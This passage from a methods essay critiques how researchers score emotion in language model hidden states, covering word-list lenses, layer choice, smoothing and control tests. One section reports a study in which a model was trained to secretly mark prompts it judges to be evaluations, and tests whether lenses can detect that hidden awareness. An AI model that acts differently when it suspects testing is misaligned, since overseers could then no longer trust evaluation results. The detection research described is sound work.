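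Each test prompt contained a framing sentence before the task. The positive version said that the stakes were low and there was plenty of time. The distressed version threatened the model with deprecation or replacement if it failed. For every token of that sentence, and for each layer from 13 to 22, the researchers took the lens's top ten words. They counted how many were on a list of positive words and how many were on a list of distress words, ignoring differences such as capitalisation. The metric is then

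valence = positive score − distress score

where each score is a count, possibly divided by some number N.

The choice of N matters a great deal. Suppose a sentence has 5 tokens. With 10 layers and 10 words each, the lens fills 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 slots. If 2 slots contain positive words and 12 contain distress words, the difference is −10, and the valence could be any of these:

| Divide by | Valence |
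| --- | --- |
| 500 slots | −0.02 |
| 10 layers | −1 |
| 5 tokens | −2 |
| Nothing | −10 |

In the study, a valence of −0.638 or lower counts as distressed. By that cut-off, our sentence is neutral if we divide by slots and distressed if we don't. Scores and cut-offs from two studies can't be compared unless both studies normalise the same way.

The study's cut-offs suggest an N that makes the score a total for the whole sentence. One classification rule requires a positive score of at least 5.28 for a prompt to count as flourishing, which would be impossible if the score were a fraction of slots. Prompts with positive framing had 23.8 positive words on average, or about 1.6 per token over a 15-token sentence. If the score were a per-token average, most of these prompts would miss the cut-off, yet the rule classified 87% of all prompts correctly. A total has the drawback that a sentence twice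 as long will collect about twice as many words.

Subtracting one score from the other loses information. A sentence with 12 positive and 12 distress words gets a valence of zero, the same as a sentence with none. In the study, cut-offs on the two separate scores classified 86.7% of prompts correctly, compared with 80.6% for cut-offs on the difference. I would report both scores alongside the valence.

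The researchers tried lists of the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 words and found no significant difference between them. Every version separated distressed from neutral prompts perfectly, so explicit threats may be too easy a test to reveal a difference.

Counting also gives full credit to a listed word ranked tenth and none to one ranked eleventh. A smoother method adds up the probabilities that the lens gives to all the listed words and takes the logarithm of the sum. But a rise from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 then changes the score as much as a rise from 0.01 to 1, so averaging over layers can give a lot of weight to layers where the words are extremely unlikely.

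### Choosing the words

The best evidence on how much the list matters comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, in which Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. They then tested whether a J-lens fitted on the original model could predict the sign before the trained model wrote anything.

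The lens score is the log probability of listed words, averaged over layers 24 to 58. One readout used "fictional" and "simulation", words taken from Anthropic's work. Another used more than 40 evaluation words, such as "benchmark" and "graded", and subtracted the score for 23 deployment words, such as "customer" and "production". The table gives each readout's AUROC at the last token before the model's reasoning. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

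| Prompts | Anthropic's words | Extended lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat (real chatbot conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test-like cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The readout with the extended lists did better on all four sets, but it also subtracted deployment words, so the longer lists may not explain all of the improvement. It was also the best of 22 readouts on these same prompts, so part of its lead could be luck. On BBH, the first word of the prompt predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a readout could do well there by tracking the question format. Without BBH, the median for the extended lists is 0.657. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested is reliable.

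A longer list also brings in more ambiguous words. The evaluation list includes "score", "trial" and "boundary", which a lens might return for a report on a cricket match. Emotion words such as "blue", "down" and "content" also have common meanings unrelated to mood. It helps to run the list on emotionless text about many subjects and remove words that appear there often.

Word lists of unequal length shift the zero point of the mood score. In the valence study, the distress list was longer than the positive one, which may be part of why distressed prompts collected an average of 34.6 distress words while positive prompts collected 23.8 positive words. Centring and scaling each list's score on neutral text, as is done for directions, removes much of this imbalance.

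Researchers can use fitted emotion directions to find words they wouldn't think of themselves. When Sofroniew and colleagues passed their "calm" direction through the logit lens, the top five tokens were "leis", "relax", "thought", "enjoyed" and "amusing"; "calm" was not among them. But if the words come from the directions, later agreement between the lens and the directions is weaker evidence that either is right. Researchers also have to finalize the word list before scoring the test texts, or their revisions will gradually fit it to those texts.

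### Emotions that need more than one token

A J-lens ranks single tokens, so a word that the tokenizer splits can appear only as a fragment. The tokens that Sofroniew and colleagues found for "afraid" include "trem" and "paran". A word list must include these fragments to catch such words, but then it also matches "tremendous" and "paranormal". Phrases such as "fed up" are harder still, because neither word suggests irritation on its own.

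*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes a remedy called Concept Lens. In one example, the model has to think of a black hole, and the J-lens returns "black" in eighth place. Concept Lens works in two steps:

1. It takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete each one in the context of the original prompt. "Black" might lead to "black hole" and "black coffee".
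2. It puts each candidate phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated fact about Paris. The hidden states over that fact, minus their usual values, give a vector for the phrase. The method then ranks phrases and single tokens together by how well their vectors match the original hidden state.

The team tested five models on 2,400 prompts that each imply a phrase without stating it. On average, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from a related method, the R-lens. Anthropic's template lens did so for 21.7%.

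Most of the failures came from the first step. When the researchers supplied the right phrase as a candidate, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. This is encouraging for mood scores, because a researcher can supply "fed up", "on edge" and "burned out" as candidates and skip the search. But these percentages measure only how often a correct phrase ranks highly, and a mood score also depends on how often an incorrect one does, such as "on edge" in a calm text.

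The method may also help detect tone. In paired conversations where someone used the same words, the phrase "humour or irony" ranked much higher when they were sarcastic than when they were sincere. Scoring from a list of single words could easily treat a sarcastic "wonderful" as sincere.

### Choosing the layers

The same direction-fitting method can measure different things at different layers. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a user who says they are feeling an emotion with one who says they are not. At the emotion word, the early layers gave similar positive readings in both cases. By the late layers, the reading was still strongly positive for the first user but had dropped to near zero for the second. An early-layer readout could therefore score "I'm not feeling afraid" as fearful.

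Their anniversary-party test, in which only the words "hard" and "good" differ, shows the same change when the context comes from an earlier sentence. In the early layers, the "happy" readings differed most at those two words and barely at all during the party sentence. The gap lasted through that sentence only in later layers, where it was widest at "throwing", near the start of the sentence. Early layers might suit a researcher studying the emotional tone of individual words, but later layers are better for reading the mood of a situation.

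Other work also points to the later layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found a common emotion representation there across several datasets. Replacing the directions fitted on one dataset with those from another had minimal effect on performance.

The arrangement of emotions relative to one another changes less with depth. Across 14 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pattern of cosines between the emotion directions was fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards. The whole arrangement can still rotate between layers while the angles within it stay the same, so each layer needs its own fitted directions.

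When a readout is fitted at every layer, the best layer's score is partly luck. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* fitted directions at every layer of two open models and reports peak correlations with human valence ratings of 0.76 and 0.83. Those peaks are useful for finding promising layers, but each is the best of several dozen results. Donnelly and colleagues measured how much choosing among layers can raise a score. Their best linear probe, a direction for evaluation awareness, had a median AUROC of 0.661 at the last token before the reasoning. When they chose layers the same way for 12 neutral directions, the 95th percentile of the scores was 0.692, higher than the probe's median.

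The valence study chose layers 13 to 22 partly because the listed words were most common there and partly because positive prompts could be identified from those layers with an AUROC above 0.7. The metric's later success on similar prompts is therefore less surprising than if the layers had been fixed in advance. The range also differed between models, at 20 to 36 for Mistral Small 24B and 38 to 61 for Qwen3.6 27B. For each emotion, the Qwen demonstration picked the layer where the cleaned direction was longest. Since hidden states tend to grow with depth, that rule favours late layers whether or not they represent the emotion best. It can also lead to comparing joy at one layer with fear at another.

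A sounder procedure is to choose the layers using separate labelled texts and keep them fixed for the real data. Averaging over a range of layers makes the result depend less on any one of them. If the readings are dot products, each layer's readings need to be scaled before averaging, or the layers whose hidden states have the largest norms will dominate.

### Averaging over tokens

A trace of raw readings is usually jagged because each token's own associations affect the reading. A moving average makes the trace easier to read, but a longer window hides more of the brief changes.

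If the window is too short, it leaves too much noise. Averaging W independent readings with spread σ reduces the noise to σ/√W, which is 0.22σ for 20 tokens. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, though, so their readings aren't independent. If each reading correlates with the next at ρ, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, the noise is approximately

σ × √[(1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ) W)]

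With ρ = 0.5, a 20-token average has noise of 0.39σ, and reducing that to 0.22σ takes about 60 tokens. For the same reason, a 20-token score should be scaled by the spread of 20-token averages in neutral text, not by the spread of single tokens.

Averaging over a long window can hide a short episode of emotion. Suppose a user writes a 200-token message in which 10 consecutive tokens about a burglar have an "afraid" score of 4 and the rest score zero. The average over a 10-token window peaks at 4, while the average over the whole message is 0.2. Real emotion readings are uneven too. In the stories used to fit Anthropic's emotion directions, each direction was generally most active where the text expressed or implied its emotion.

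In the valence study, distress and positive words were most common near the end of the framing sentence. By the last token of the prompt, the differences in valence were no longer very significant, so reading only that token would have missed most of the effect. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, the extended word lists had an AUROC of 0.821 on WildChat just before the model's reasoning, but only 0.527 a quarter of the way through it. Averaging over the whole reasoning would have diluted the signal with near-random readings.

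Windows also shouldn't cross from one speaker to another, because an average over both would describe neither.

The position of the smoothing window affects when a change appears to start. Suppose fear begins at token 100. A 21-token window centred on each token includes ten later tokens, so the smoothed trace starts to rise at token 90, and a reader might think the model anticipated the threat. A window that covers only the current token and the previous 20 starts to rise at token 100 but doesn't reach its full height until token 120. That delay is preferable to the early rise in a study of whether one change came before another.

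Even a well-chosen average can't distinguish steady unease from a brief shock. Ten readings of 1.2 have the same mean as two readings of 6 and eight of zero. The share of tokens above a fixed level, such as 2, separates them because it is zero for the steady passage and 20% for the other. This share is safer to report than the maximum, which depends on a single token, often one that carries no meaning of its own.

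## Checking that the scores follow the emotions they name

A mood score can follow something other than the emotion it is named for, even if it has a sensible baseline and a smooth trace. Researchers have several ways to check for this, and passing some checks is much stronger evidence than passing others. The weakest checks look only at the fitted directions, while the strongest change the emotion in a text, or in the model itself, and test whether the score changes to match.

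### The words a direction promotes

The quickest check is to pass an emotion direction through the logit lens and read the top-ranked tokens. For Sonnet 4.5's "sad" direction, Sofroniew and colleagues found "grief", "tears" and "lonely" among the top five. The lowest-ranked tokens show what the direction points away from. For "calm", the lowest five included "desperate" and a swear word, so that direction may partly measure the absence of a crisis.

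Someone looking for a theme can find one in almost any five words, so researchers should set the pass criterion before they see the lists of top tokens. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, did this for six versions of Google's Gemma 2, the base and instruction-tuned models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell used Anthropic's method to fit directions in each model and tested the 12 emotions whose top tokens Anthropic had published. An emotion passed if at least two of its top five tokens were emotion-related. A new Claude session graded the lists in random order, and Hollowell kept its grades unchanged.

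| Gemma 2 model | Emotions that passed, of 12 | Related tokens in the top five for "guilty" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2B base | 10 | blames, blamed |
| 2B tuned | 7 | blamed |
| 9B base | 9 | none |
| 9B tuned | 9 | none |
| 27B base | 10 | guilt |
| 27B tuned | 11 | guilt, hamed, responsabilità |

Overall, 56 of the 72 lists passed. "Happy", "proud", "desperate" and "surprised" passed in every model, but "calm" passed only in the tuned 27B. In the other models, its top tokens were generically positive, and the rubric gave no credit for words that share an emotion's valence without naming it. This failure matters because a "calm" score from such a direction may rise on any pleasant text, including excited text. Sonnet 4.5's list for "calm", which has "relax" next to "enjoyed" and "amusing", would be borderline.

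The failures for "guilty" are less clear. In the base 27B model, "guilt" came first, but the other four tokens were unrelated fragments and foreign words, so the emotion failed the check. The base 2B model passed with two forms of one verb. Because a single token can change whether an emotion passes, the overall pattern is more reliable than any one result, and Hollowell relies only on the pattern.

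The lens can also cause a failure. Hollowell tracked how highly each direction ranked its own emotion word among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. In the 27B models, the median rank was about 128,000 in the first layer, which is close to chance, and didn't reach the top 10,000 until layer 23 of 46. In the smaller models, it was in the top 10,000 from the start. Directions built from the 27B models' input embeddings already had much of the emotion structure, so an unreadable token list in an early layer doesn't show that the emotion is missing.

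Researchers can also read a direction through the J-lens, which corrects for some of the change between layers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) does this in two ways for directions that represent a model's assistant persona. The first ranks all words by the dot product between the direction and each word's J-lens vector. For a fear direction, the top of that list could fill up with near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared". The second approximates the direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. Once "afraid" is in the sum, "scared" adds little, so the next word can be something different. If that word is "night", the fear stories probably had too many dark settings.

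If one token in 50 were emotion-related, a random direction would meet Hollowell's criterion about 0.4% of the time, so a direction is unlikely to pass by luck. But a direction can promote the right words and still respond to the wrong texts, which might happen if it was fitted to stories that name the emotion.

### Agreement with human ratings

Another check finds the two axes along which all the directions vary most and compares them with people's ratings of valence and arousal. A readout fails this check if those axes follow something else, such as how formal the stories are.

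Sofroniew and colleagues had ratings for only 45 emotions, so their correlations for Sonnet 4.5 have wide confidence intervals. The correlation was 0.81 for valence (95% CI roughly 0.68 to 0.89) and 0.66 for arousal (roughly 0.46 to 0.80).

Hollowell found both axes in all six Gemma 2 models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. The arousal correlation depended heavily on the choice of layer. In the base 2B model, it rose from 0.50 at layer 17 to 0.66 at layer 18, a gain nearly as large as the difference between the base 2B and 27B models. Instruction tuning raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation at every size, but by less than 0.15, the smallest difference Hollowell had decided in advance to count. The first axis also accounted for less of the variation in larger models (32% in the base 2B model and 27% in the base 27B),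 so a single valence score leaves out more of what a larger model represents.

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a team at ETH Zurich repeated the check on Google's Gemma-4-E4B and on Apertus-8B, whose weights and training data are both open. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions without naming the emotion, and the team ran both sets of stories through both models. They fitted directions at almost every layer and compared the two largest axes with ratings from a published word lexicon.

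| Model | Writer of the stories | Best valence correlation | Valence two thirds of the way through | Best arousal correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.69 | 0.21 (layer 1) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.57 | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.02 | 0.20 (layer 40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.10 | 0.43 (layer 36) |

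The valence correlation peaked at similar values in the two models, but at different layers. In Apertus-8B, it was close to zero from layer 2 to layer 17, then rose quickly and stayed high. In Gemma-4-E4B, on the model's own stories, it fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and stayed at or below 0.21 after that. Someone who copied Anthropic's choice of layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, would have found a good valence axis in Apertus-8B and almost none in Gemma-4-E4B.

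Gemma-4-E4B probably still represents valence after layer 16. The team concludes that it does, since the overall arrangement of the emotion directions stayed similar from layer to layer. Some other difference between the stories may have become the largest axis, leaving valence on a smaller one. Predicting the ratings from the first ten or so axes together, and testing on emotions left out of the fit, would detect valence even if it had moved off the largest axis.

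The arousal correlation depended more on which model wrote the stories than on which model read them. Both models had correlations about twice as high on Gemma's stories as on Apertus's, so the explanation can't be that each model reads its own prose best. The team suggests that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical cues, but didn't analyse the texts. With only nine stories per emotion, each emotion could cover at most nine of the 100 topics. The topics therefore couldn't cancel as they do in Anthropic's design, and some of the variation in the directions must come from topic. A weak arousal axis is a reason to look at the stories before drawing conclusions about the model.

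A close match to the human ratings is weak evidence that a readout works, because simple text embeddings might match them too, as Sofroniew and colleagues expected. Hollowell tested a similar idea by building directions from each Gemma model's embedding table, which holds the fixed token vectors the model looks up before any layer runs. These directions matched the valence ratings at r = 0.48 to 0.51, but their correlations with the arousal ratings were only 0.13 to 0.18, small enough to be due to chance. Much of the valence match therefore comes from the token embeddings, and the arousal match is better evidence that the layers have added something.

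The check also can't show that any individual emotion is labeled correctly. If someone accidentally swapped the labels on the "afraid" and "angry" directions, every fear score would measure anger, but the two correlations would hardly change, because people rate both emotions as unpleasant and intense.

Two models can have nearly the same pattern of similarities between emotions and still give different readings on the same text. This pattern was almost identical in the base and tuned versions of each Gemma 2 model. Hollowell applied the tuned model's directions to both versions on 500 neutral dialogues and subtracted each version's average hidden state. The two versions' average readings for the 171 emotions correlated at 0.83 for 2B and 0.95 for 27B, but at −0.12 for 9B. A few highly variable dimensions caused the disagreement at 9B, which comparing only the similarities between directions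 would not have revealed.

### Passages from a new source

To test the readings, researchers need texts that they didn't use to fit the readout. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their directions over a large collection of documents and chatbot conversations, and found that the passages with the highest readings for each emotion did illustrate that emotion. The same kind of search had cast doubt on their classifier for lasting emotional states.

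Checking only the highest-scoring passages misses two kinds of error. A direction may give low scores to most of the fearful passages in the collection, or moderately high scores to thousands of ordinary ones. A fairer check would be to sample, say, 20 passages from each tenth of the range of scores and have people judge the emotion in each without seeing its score. If the readout works, the share they call fearful should rise steadily from the lowest tenth to the highest.

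The team also wrote 12 short messages from users, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. One user hears someone breaking in while their phone is about to die ("afraid"). Another has watched a coworker get promoted for a project the user built alone ("angry"), and a third is drinking tea and watching the rain ("calm"). For each message, the researchers measured the directions for all 12 emotions at the colon before Claude's reply. The high readings occurred where the direction matched the message's intended emotion.

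A grid like this supports two comparisons. In each row, the matching emotion should have the highest of the 12 readings, and in each column, the direction should read higher on its own message than on the other 11. The column comparison is fairer for raw readings because it isn't affected by a direction that is high on every message, as "loving" was at that colon.

Testing twelve messages can reveal a broken readout but can't show that a readout is accurate. Even if all twelve passed, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. With only one message per emotion, we also can't tell whether the "desperate" direction responded to despair or to an eviction notice. No message names its target emotion, but some name a related emotion. For example, the user in the "loving" message feels "grateful", which is also one of the 171 emotion words.

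Leaving out emotion words would not solve the problem, because other words still reveal the emotion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on 709 stories about 12 emotions. Another researcher had generated the stories with Anthropic's prompt and had already discarded 493 others, nearly all because they named an emotion. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' *static embeddings*, fixed vectors that summarise which words tend to appear together. The average ignores word order, and "sharp" has the same vector in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". Directions fitted to these averages still separated each emotion from the other 11 in stories on new topics, with average AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88.

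Simple word counts may do about as well. Hollowell split the 100 story topics into two halves and used word counts to match each emotion in one half with the same emotion in the other. The matches were correct for about 88% of the 171 emotions, and removing single-word emotion names from the text made no difference. A readout that passes a test on implicit stories may therefore be responding to vocabulary such as "trembling" and "footsteps" rather than to what is happening to the character.

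### Changing one number

To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, a test can change the situation while leaving the words almost untouched. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote templates with a blank for a number that changes how alarming the message is. In one, a user has just taken some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, and the number ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion readings at the colon before Claude's reply varied with the number. The team takes this as evidence that the directions follow the meaning of a prompt and not just its wording.

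Their other Tylenol prompts, with 1000 or 8000 mg, differ in a single digit. The early layers showed no systematic difference in emotion readings at that digit. The gap in the "terrified" reading grew in later layers and was largest at the colon. Neither digit is frightening by itself, so vocabulary is a poor explanation for this result.

It could still be a response to large numbers. A second template in which a larger number is safer would settle that. The table gives invented "afraid" scores, scaled on neutral text, for two readouts:

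| Message | Readout A | Readout B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user took 1000 mg | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The user took 8000 mg | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| The user has insulin for 1 more week | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| The user has insulin for 8 more weeks | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Both readouts pass on the Tylenol messages, but readout A follows the danger, while readout B follows only the size of the number. The two numbers in a pair should also have the same number of digits, as in Anthropic's example, because a tokenizer may split 900 and 10,000 into different numbers of tokens.

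Using several doses makes the test stricter. The score should barely change between two safe doses and rise once the dose becomes dangerous. A readout that climbs by the same amount for every extra milligram is tracking the number of milligrams rather than the danger. Researchers should also name the emotion in advance. Five random readings fall in increasing order once in 120 tries on average, so if all 171 directions gave random readings, one or two would still be expected to rise with every increase in dose.

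A rising "afraid" score doesn't show that the readout measures fear, because a Tylenol overdose might also raise "desperate", "nervous" and, if the model is preparing a sympathetic reply, "loving". To support the label, a researcher needs a second set of templates in which a number changes a different emotion. The number could be how many times a landlord has ignored a tenant's calls about a broken heater. "Angry" should rise more than "afraid" as the ignored calls increase, and "afraid" should rise more than "angry" as the Tylenol dose increases. If both scores rise equally in both sets, the readout measures general alarm.

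The same test can be used on word lists for a J-lens, but the lists should leave out words that describe the situation. If the fear list includes "danger" or "overdose", the score will rise with the dose even if the lens never returns a word for fear.

### Recovering an induced state

All of these texts contain some sign of the emotion, even if only a digit. A harder test is to put the model into a state that the scored words don't reveal and check whether the readout can detect it. For example, a researcher could ask the model to keep an emotion in mind while it describes how to repot a plant, then score only the sentences about the plant.

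The lens collection *jspace lenses* includes a small test on covert emotions. It lists the top words that J-lenses returned for five open models under six covert emotional states, and tabulates how the emotion readings changed. Each lens came from only 75 to 100 Wikipedia prompts, and four of the five models belong to the Gemma 4 family, including one that is a modified copy of another. Six states and five models make 30 cases, and random guessing would get about five right. The collection's description gives no accuracy for the test, so the test is more useful as an example of a design than as evidence.

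An instruction to keep fear in mind also puts the word "fear" in the context, where attention can retrieve it at any later token. So a high score on the plant sentences might show only that the model remembers the instruction. A control prompt could mention fear without asking the model to keep it in mind, for instance by saying that the previous user asked about it. If the score is just as high after the control prompt, the readout hasn't recovered a state induced by the instruction.

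Steering, which means adding an activation pattern to the hidden states, induces a state without any words. In Berg and Kaiser's two-zone experiment, the model's later choice shifted in proportion to the strength of the added pattern. Random patterns of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The design would also suit a readout, with a mood score on later, identical text replacing the choice. This may well be feasible, since Berg and Kaiser cite work by Sauers and colleagues (2026) in which brief interventions left emotion-related traces detectable hundreds of tokens later.

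The main danger in such a test is circularity. If the "afraid" direction is scaled to length 1, adding 3 units of it to a hidden state raises the state's dot product with that direction by exactly 3, whatever the model does next. The readings should therefore come from later tokens, after the intervention has stopped, and ideally from a different readout, such as a J-lens word list when the induced pattern is a fitted direction.

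The readout passes if its score rises with the dose, rises more for the induced emotion than for others, and stays near its baseline after random patterns of the same size. If random patterns also raise the score, the readout is measuring disturbance in general. If the scores for all unpleasant emotions rise together, the readout can detect valence but can't support a label such as "afraid". A flat score is harder to interpret, because the readout may have missed the state or the state may have faded before the scored text began. Also scoring the first few tokens after the intervention would help distinguish these two cases.

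## Ruling out other explanations for a score

A readout that scores fearful passages above calm ones may be responding to something other than fear that accompanies it in the test texts. Fearful passages contain words like "scream", are often set in the dark, and are generally unpleasant. A classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can also find a pattern in pure noise. Each of these explanations predicts a particular result on an extra test that takes fairly little work to run.

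| Other explanation | Control | Result that favours the other explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional words | A classifier that only counts words | It does about as well as the readout |
| Topic | Paired texts with the same people and setting, with and without the emotion | The score barely differs within a pair |
| Style | Vivid or dramatic texts without emotion | They score as high as emotional texts |
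| General negativity | Texts with other unpleasant emotions | "Afraid" rises as much for grief as for fear |
| A flexible classifier | The same fit with shuffled labels | Accuracy stays well above guessing |
| Any direction would do | Random directions | They score about as well |
| Ordinary variation | Neutral or everyday text | Its scores overlap heavily with those of emotional text |

### Counting words

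A readout that responds to "I am furious" may be detecting anger or just the word "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short texts for telling the two apart. In 192 of them, a character's situation evokes one of eight emotions, but the text never uses the emotion's name or a close synonym. Each of these has a matched neutral version. In one pair, with texts of 82 and 81 words, a man looks at papers about his daughter's college fund. In the "rage" version, the balance is zero and his brother has signed six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the balance has grown and the six transactions are automatic deposits.

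Keeman then ran word-based tools on the texts to see what they could detect. VADER, which combines sentiment ratings of individual words, still separated the emotional texts from their neutral twins, mostly because of words for events, such as "death" and "died". But its scores often had the wrong sign, with a median slightly above zero for rage and well below zero for amazement. The NRC lexicon, which lists words associated with each emotion, matched 6.0% of the words in the emotional texts and 7.1% in the neutral ones.

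Both tools take their word ratings from elsewhere, so they are a lenient test. A readout fitted on these texts should be compared with a word counter trained on the same texts, which could learn that "withdrawal" goes with rage here. Such a counter might do quite well, since Barenholtz's averaged word vectors separated emotions in stories that never named them.

The usual word counter is TF-IDF followed by logistic regression. TF-IDF gives each word in a text the weight

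count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

If "the" appears in all 1,000 texts in a collection, it gets a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. A word that appears twice in one text and in only ten of the 1,000 overall gets a weight of 2 × log 100, or about 9.2, in that text. The method ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the dog scared the boy" from "the boy scared the dog".

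Word counting is a strong baseline for a readout of hidden states. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that require analysing a model's written reasoning, for example to predict what the model will do next. On data unlike the training data, TF-IDF (a method based on word counts) and classifiers trained on hidden states often beat a language model prompted to do the same tasks.

A commenter on the public review of the J-lens method compared the lens with TF-IDF. The test used a released lens for Qwen2.5 7B on a model that silently follows hints in its prompts, where the true answers were known. The commenter registered in advance how far the lens would have to beat TF-IDF. On held-out data the lens scored 0.746 and TF-IDF 0.690, a smaller lead than the required margin. The commenter concluded that the lens has no proven advantage yet over reading the transcript. The lens still kept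 some signal when the written reasoning was removed, scoring 0.620, compared with 0.59 when random stretches of the same length were removed.

The same test included a control for false alarms, in which the commenter removed the hints from the prompts, kept the labels from the hinted versions, and checked whether the lens could still predict them. It scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. If guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, the whole interval is above chance, although the commenter describes the result as chance. In that case, some of the 0.746 score may come from the questions themselves, for instance because the model follows hints more often on hard questions. The test was about hints, so it doesn't show how well a J-lens reads mood, but a mood study could use the same design.

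### Topic, style and general negativity

A readout can find the right texts by detecting their *topic* rather than their emotion. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers searched a Llama model for internal features that respond to particular emotions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, few of which are active at once. The top-ranked feature for boredom promoted "wait", "waiting" and "patience". A feature that detects waiting finds bored characters because they often wait. The top-ranked feature for excitement promoted "festival" and "concert", and the one for confusion promoted "street" and "sidewalk".

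Paired texts on the same topic control for the topic's effect on the score. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) kept a topic, such as a PhD programme, reversed the valence of what happens, and checked whether the difference in the model's scores changed sign. It did in 69% of cases for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 80% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, and 85% for a Qwen model with 3 billion. Guessing would give 50%. Topic alone can't produce those rates, but the two versions still use different words to convey valence, so a reversal could come from vocabulary.

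*Style* includes sentence structure and the prompt's template. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) describes a control for both. Its valence axis, fitted on nine emotion stories, separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUROC above 0.83. When the researchers replaced every content word in the stories with an invented English-sounding word and refitted the axis, the AUROC fell to about 0.52. Grammar and template therefore contributed almost nothing to the original score. But the invented words removed topic, vocabulary and emotion together, so the control doesn't show how much each of those contributed.

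Vivid description is another feature of style that tends to accompany emotion. Keeman's set has 48 detailed passages without human stakes, such as one about a lathe machining brass. A readout that scores them highly is responding to descriptive detail. Keeman takes a low score on them, together with a high score on the emotional texts, as evidence that a readout detects emotion. This test seems insufficient because the passages also lack conflict between people, so a readout that detects conflict instead of emotion would pass it.

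*General negativity* is the likeliest alternative for a fear or distress score. Keeman's texts help here, because they place all eight emotions in the same six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal and medical failure. Suppose an "afraid" readout gives these invented average scores within one kind of situation:

| Texts | "Afraid" score | Valence score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terror | 2.5 | −3.0 |
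| Grief | 2.3 | −3.0 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Fearful text scores 2.4 higher than neutral text on the readout. Grief text, which is equally unpleasant here, scores 2.2 higher than neutral text. Only 0.2 of the gap is therefore specific to fear, and a comparison with neutral text alone would not show this.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

A linear classifier on a residual stream of 4,096 numbers can almost always fit any labelling of 400 stories perfectly, even a random one, so accuracy on the training stories is worthless as evidence. To measure how well the fitting procedure can score by luck, a researcher shuffles the emotion labels, refits everything and scores the held-out stories, then repeats this many times. Each repeat must also redo any choice of layer, because picking the best of 40 layers raises the score even for shuffled labels. If none of 999 shuffles scores as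 high as the real labels, the chance of doing so well by luck is about 1 in 1,000.

Shuffling each story's label separately can't reveal whether a classifier memorises topics, because topics then carry no information about the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed *control tasks* to detect a similar problem, classifiers that memorise words. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a classifier could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

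For mood, a researcher could assign each story topic to group A or B at random. If a classifier reaches 95% on "afraid or calm" and 90% on "A or B" for new stories about the same topics, it is good at learning topics, which may account for part of the 95%. The researcher would then need to test the emotion classifier on topics it has never seen.

Random directions can sometimes score above chance. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, they had an AUROC of about 0.51 on film-review sentences, which is close to chance. But in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), logistic regression combined scores from random seven-dimensional subspaces and reached 0.68 to 0.70 on the same kind of sentence, and about 0.75 on tweets. A trained classifier can predict sentiment even from random directions because hidden states carry sentiment along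 so many directions. The random baseline therefore needs the same number of dimensions and the same training as the readout.

### Hollowell's replication and everyday text

Testing a readout on neutral and everyday texts shows how often it gives a high score when the text doesn't warrant one. Hollowell ran this control at scale in the replication on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, taking the main readings at layer 31 of 46.

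The overall geometry was much like Claude's. The two largest axes accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variation, and the emotions formed similar families, though the boundaries between families changed with the random starting point of the clustering. Arousal matched human ratings only with the full set of emotions. With random subsets of 27, it moved off the second axis about two times in three, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

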